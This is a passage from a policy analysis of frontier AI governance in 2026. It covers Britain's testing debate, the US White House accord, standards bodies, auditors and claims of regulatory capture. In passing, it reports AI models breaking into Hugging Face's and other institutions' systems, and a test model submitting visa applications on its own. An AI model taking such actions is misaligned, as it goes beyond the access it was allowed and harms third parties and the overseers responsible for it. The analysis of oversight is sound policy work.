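Defenders of the current system can reply that access without powers is better than no access. AISI would not have seen an early version of Opus 4.5 or the full reasoning of Mythos 5 without the companies' help. The companies have reasons to keep helping, since they get free expert testing and can tell customers that a government has examined their models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls AISI's work under this system "invaluable".

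The committee nevertheless wants more than voluntary cooperation. Its list of ten gaps in British AI policy includes the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of any power to restrict or halt a release. In December 2026 Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected compulsory independent testing of frontier models. He argued that most frontier development takes place in the US and China, and that Britain could lose access to the technology if it adopted rules alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

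Two months earlier, though, the government had proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies based anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). These positions may be compatible, because a power to inspect when necessary is different from a duty to test every model before release. The power to inspect could be useful to AISI even if the government seldom used it, since companies would know that refusing a voluntary test might lead to a compulsory one.

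Reynolds's concern is reasonable for a country with less market power than the US or the EU, but the events of September 2026 showed that Britain can lose access without passing any law. The EU already has powers of compulsion and may soon provide better evidence about their risks. If frontier developers keep releasing their best models in the EU at about the same time as elsewhere, the argument that such powers drive companies away will look much weaker.

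## The 2026 US accord: companies and government drafting minimum standards

The United States has adopted a voluntary pact on AI, while Britain debates compulsory testing of AI models. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The six companies have since promised to have minimum standards for their internal safety controls by the end of January 2027. It is too early to judge what the standards will contain.

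### From release talks to deadlines

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2026 | Trump signs an order asking developers for early access to frontier models |
| Early July | Officials and companies negotiate voluntary standards for releasing models |
| 14 July | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes an industry-funded standards body |
| 15 September | OpenAI confirms it is working on such a body with Anthropic and Google |
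| 29 September | Trump and the six companies sign the accord |
| 15 October | A White House task force adopts its charter |
| 3 December | The companies agree on deadlines |
| 31 December | Each company must have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards must be in place, and an independent board committee should have met |

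The summer talks were about when and how companies release new models. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that the standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who gets access, in the US and abroad. The June order behind the talks was weaker than an earlier draft, which would have given the government much longer to review a model.

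The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a more ambitious proposal from Hassabis for a body that would receive frontier models up to thirty days before release and test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process had been shown to work, they would have to take part to release a model in the US. Three days after Hassabis published the idea, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

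In a September statement, OpenAI confirmed only that the three companies were working on the idea. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), there was no consensus on how to proceed.

The accord deals mainly with each company's own arrangements. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, its four points cover internal controls, the staff who oversee them, outside assessments, and review by an independent board committee. The signatories were under some pressure to act because OpenAI's models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and of other institutions around the world. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start", and NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes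 that the text leaves room for later regulation. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

A task force launched in early October is supposed to put the accord into practice. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. By mid-October it had taken its first "action", prompted by an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

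The task force has 120 days to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development. It has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and control over models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). If the 120 days run from the charter's adoption, they end on 12 February 2027, twelve days after the companies' minimum standards are due. The government may therefore finish its assessment too late to influence the first version of the standards.

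### Who writes the minimum standards

The companies will most likely draft the accord's minimum standards themselves. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the signatories commit to "minimum internal standards for internal controls". These controls should monitor models' alignment in critical areas and ensure that models do not get into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards. But the accord also encourages the companies to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. They may therefore agree on a common minimum.

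Officials have a smaller role here than in most of the earlier cases. They met the companies on 3 December and announced the dates, but the published commitments do not include them in any drafting group. Vinh Nguyen, who wrote *Five Ways* and is a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects the task force to offer voluntary guidance while industry leads. In the automatic braking talks, by comparison, US regulators bargained over test speeds and dates.

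The published commitments do not provide for public comment or for approval by an outside body. Each company's board committee will review compliance with the accord, which is the closest the commitments come to approval. The companies only "aim" to hold that review meeting by 31 January, the day the standards are due, so a committee could review compliance with standards finished the same day.

It matters who writes the standards. Suppose two companies each write one to prevent a repeat of the visa incident. The first requires staff to review unusual outside activity by test models once a week. The second requires the company to block every outside connection that the safety team has not approved in advance. A test model at the first company could submit dozens of visa applications before anyone looked at the logs, yet an auditor who checked each company against its own standard could pass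 both.

Several things are not yet known:

- whether there will be one set of standards or six
- whether the companies will publish them
- whether officials will see drafts or ask for changes
- what qualifications an auditor needs, and what the auditor may inspect
- when the first audits must finish

In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) points out that the companies have promised to hire auditors by a certain date but have not set a deadline for completing an audit.

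The standards are due 124 days after the signing, whereas the committee that wrote DO-178C took almost seven years. Working this quickly is easier when nobody has to resolve objections from outside the company, and when a company can meet the deadline by writing down what it already does.

### What follows a breach

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) raised questions about enforcement when Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson first described the pact to reporters, before its text was public. Trump's answer was that the companies are "going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). A company has a motive to expose a rival's failings, but it would have to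 know about them, and it might hesitate if its own record were no better.

Breaking the accord could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and false safety claims might count as deception. Duball noted that Trump left the commission out when listing the agencies that would deal with AI misuse. California's SB 53 also forbids large developers to make materially misleading statements about how they follow their published safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million. If a company put its accord standards into its framework, ignoring them could break state law.

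Either side in a future negligence case could also cite the accord standards as evidence, as with any industry standard, and OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. The companies' lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the wording modest, since a standard that commits companies to blocking every unapproved connection is more useful to a plaintiff than one that commits them to regular reviews.

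### The brokers' regulator

Hassabis modelled the proposed standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA depends heavily on federal law, which requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to join a registered association. FINRA is the only such association, so those brokerages cannot quit over its rules and keep trading.

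FINRA must also file its proposed rules with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, which publishes them for comment. The SEC must approve most of them before they take effect. Minor ones take effect at once, but the SEC can suspend them. If a broker breaks a rule, FINRA can fine or suspend the broker, or expel the firm. The broker can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

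| | FINRA | The accord, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Compulsory for almost all brokerages that deal with the public | Voluntary, with six signatories |
| Approval of rules | SEC, after public comment | No outside approval announced |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None announced |
| Governance | Public governors outnumber industry's | Each company's own board committee |

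The accord has none of the three features that give FINRA its power over members. Hassabis's plan would eventually add the first by requiring developers to take part before releasing a model. The companies could agree by contract to fine one another, but a member that objected to a fine could leave.

An AI standards body would almost certainly need an act of Congress to gain real powers. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably cannot hold such power without government supervision. A body that could keep an AI model off the market would face the same objection. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, and Johnson has called consensus in Congress "elusive". Nguyen still expects the task force to consider whether new laws are needed. Clayton knows FINRA's model of regulation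 well, having overseen FINRA as chair of the SEC.

FINRA's record is also mixed. Its predecessor received several credible warnings about Allen Stanford, who sold fraudulent certificates of deposit, years before the scheme collapsed in 2009.

AI would be harder to oversee than stockbroking in some ways. FINRA has thousands of members, so no single firm can threaten its budget or dominate its rulemaking. An AI body with six members might lose a sixth of its money and some of the most important models if one left. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that an evaluator's findings could be national security secrets, a problem stockbroking never posed. A body with early access to every leading company's models would be a very attractive target for foreign spies. Secrecy would also make public comment harder, since a useful comment on a test for biological weapons knowledge might require details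 that nobody wants to publish.

In their July article, policy specialists Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy say they do not think these problems are reasons to wait. They mainly recommend separating three jobs: defining what "safe" means, building shared testing tools, and running the evaluations. Companies could pay for the tools, but no money from AI companies should go towards the definitions, because whoever pays for those can influence the result before any test begins. The three also warn that benchmarks go out of date quickly.

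This design would address much of the concern about capture, but it depends on neutral funding that nobody has yet promised. It would also work only if a body without industry funding could hire people who understand the newest models. Hassabis argued that most of the money would have to come from industry, partly to attract such people.

In October Nguyen made suggestions that would be easier to adopt. A self-regulatory body could start with the six companies, then add a second class of members, including banks and hospitals that use AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups. If the companies rejected advice from these new members, the members could say so publicly or take the matter to a government overseer. Nguyen also wants civil-society groups to nominate an organisation to explain which harms the groups consider most serious.

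Without such a channel, Nguyen predicts, the companies will focus on whether AI can develop itself, on dangerous cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, and on whether they can control their systems. These serious risks overlap heavily with those that companies must assess under the EU's code of practice. But the list would leave out child safety and personal privacy, and people who care about them would have to argue for adding them after the companies had settled the first version.

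### Who checks the auditors?

The accord relies on outside auditors, and two firms that sell audits have complained that it sets no rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this a giant loophole and asked who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argued that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Established firms would probably benefit from entry requirements, but their complaint is reasonable. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, and both know that another firm would be less demanding, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that issued risky securities paid for the ratings.

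Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more complete system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They wanted governments to license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. For AI agents that break into other people's systems, it might work like this:

1. **Government sets the outcome.** It decides that agents may cause no more than one unauthorised intrusion per million tasks.
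2. **Private regulators apply for licences.** Each must show that its methods can achieve that outcome. One might monitor agents' network traffic, while another might specialise in testing before release.
3. **Companies choose a regulator.** They must hire a licensed one and follow its rules, but they can pick the one whose methods suit them best.
4. **Government checks the results.** If a regulator's clients cause too many intrusions, it can lose its licence.

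This approach is attractive because officials would only have to say what result the public wants and measure whether it happens, without needing to know how to secure an AI agent. Private regulators would compete to find cheaper ways of achieving that result, and could pay salaries that attract technical staff. The accord has something like the third step, since companies must hire an auditor, but it lacks the other three.

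Competition between regulators could also lower standards, because companies might look for the most lenient one. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the threat of a regulator losing its licence is meant to prevent this, so government must measure outcomes well. If intrusions are independent, about three million tasks without one would give 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in a million. A large AI company could plausibly supply that many tasks, provided it logged every intrusion honestly. The method would not work for a disaster that could happen only once, because withdrawing a licence afterwards would be too late.

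Clark's position at Anthropic is a reason for some caution, because the company would be a customer of the regulators the paper proposes. But Clark and Hadfield first published the idea in 2019, before Anthropic existed, when Clark worked at OpenAI. The proposal would also require more than any American company has agreed to under the accord.

### "Cartel" and "regulatory capture"

Some of the sharpest objections to a joint standards body have come from competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post quoted by The Straits Times, he accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute is over who writes them. Cohere has a commercial interest in saying this, but companies have misused safety standards against competitors before.

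In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep a plastic alternative out of an influential safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting. Plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws could apply to this conduct even though many governments routinely adopted the code as law. Encouragement from the White House might not protect AI companies either if they used joint standards to exclude a rival. A court would be much less likely to object to standards that were open to comment and based on evidence about risk.

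Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for considerably more regulation than the accord contains. His November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would require frontier laboratories to undergo risk assessments and outside testing, and to have evaluators working in their offices. The legislation would also let the government block risky training. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

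Evaluators inside a laboratory could notice problems that the company does not mention, such as an engineer's warning that nobody follows up. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and generally moves them after seven years at most, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. AI evaluators would need a similar rule, perhaps with a shorter limit, because they would probably come from the same small professional community as the people they evaluate. They would check the company's work instead of helping to write its standards, which would avoid one of the conflicts that embedded regulators face.

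Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, because Stigler's theory predicts that established companies will seek rules that keep competitors out, and Anthropic can afford compliance staff that a start-up cannot. But under Carpenter and Moss's definition, Sacks would also have to show that the plan would move policy away from the public interest, for example by imposing the same costs on small developers whose models pose little danger. A law that applied only to the largest developers would put most of its burden on Anthropic and its closest rivals.

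By the same test, the accord would count as capture only if companies had used it to prevent rules that the public needed. A voluntary pact can also serve an industry's interests if it replaces stricter law, and Duball describes this one as a stopgap for federal legislation. Amodei signed the accord and then asked for legislation, so the six signatories do not all seem to want the same thing.

Others judge the accord by whether they think laws should follow it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that AI's harms can be reduced only through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers.

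### Studies of influence on AI policy

Research on capture in AI policy is still thin. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how industry influences regulation. These were the channels that the experts named most often:

| Channel | Experts who named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems get attention | 15 |
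| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control over information | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Sacks worries instead about excessive rules that protect incumbents, so the two sides can easily misunderstand each other when they both talk about "capture".

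These figures show what 17 experts thought, not how often each kind of influence occurs or how well it works. Lobbying leaves records of meetings and spending, so a researcher could check some of what the experts said about it. Agenda-setting is much harder to confirm. If officials and companies both focus on cyberattacks, the companies may have persuaded the officials, or both may have noticed the same attacks.

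A 2026 analysis of 100 news articles sorted industry's influence into 27 mechanisms. The list can show investigators what to look for. But reporters write about conflict and scandal more than routine committee work, so the articles probably over-represent dramatic methods. An official who gradually adopts a company's view of a technical question will rarely make the news. The number of mechanisms also depends on how finely the researchers divided their categories, so it doesn't measure how captured AI policy is.

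Because the accord process is so recent, researchers have a chance to collect better evidence. They could save each company's plan for technical controls when it appears in December, then compare it with the January standards and with what outsiders had asked for in the meantime. If the companies also released the drafts they exchanged, researchers could see which companies asked for a weaker clause and whether an official objected. This would be much harder to reconstruct in five years, when the people involved may have changed jobs and the early drafts may be gone.
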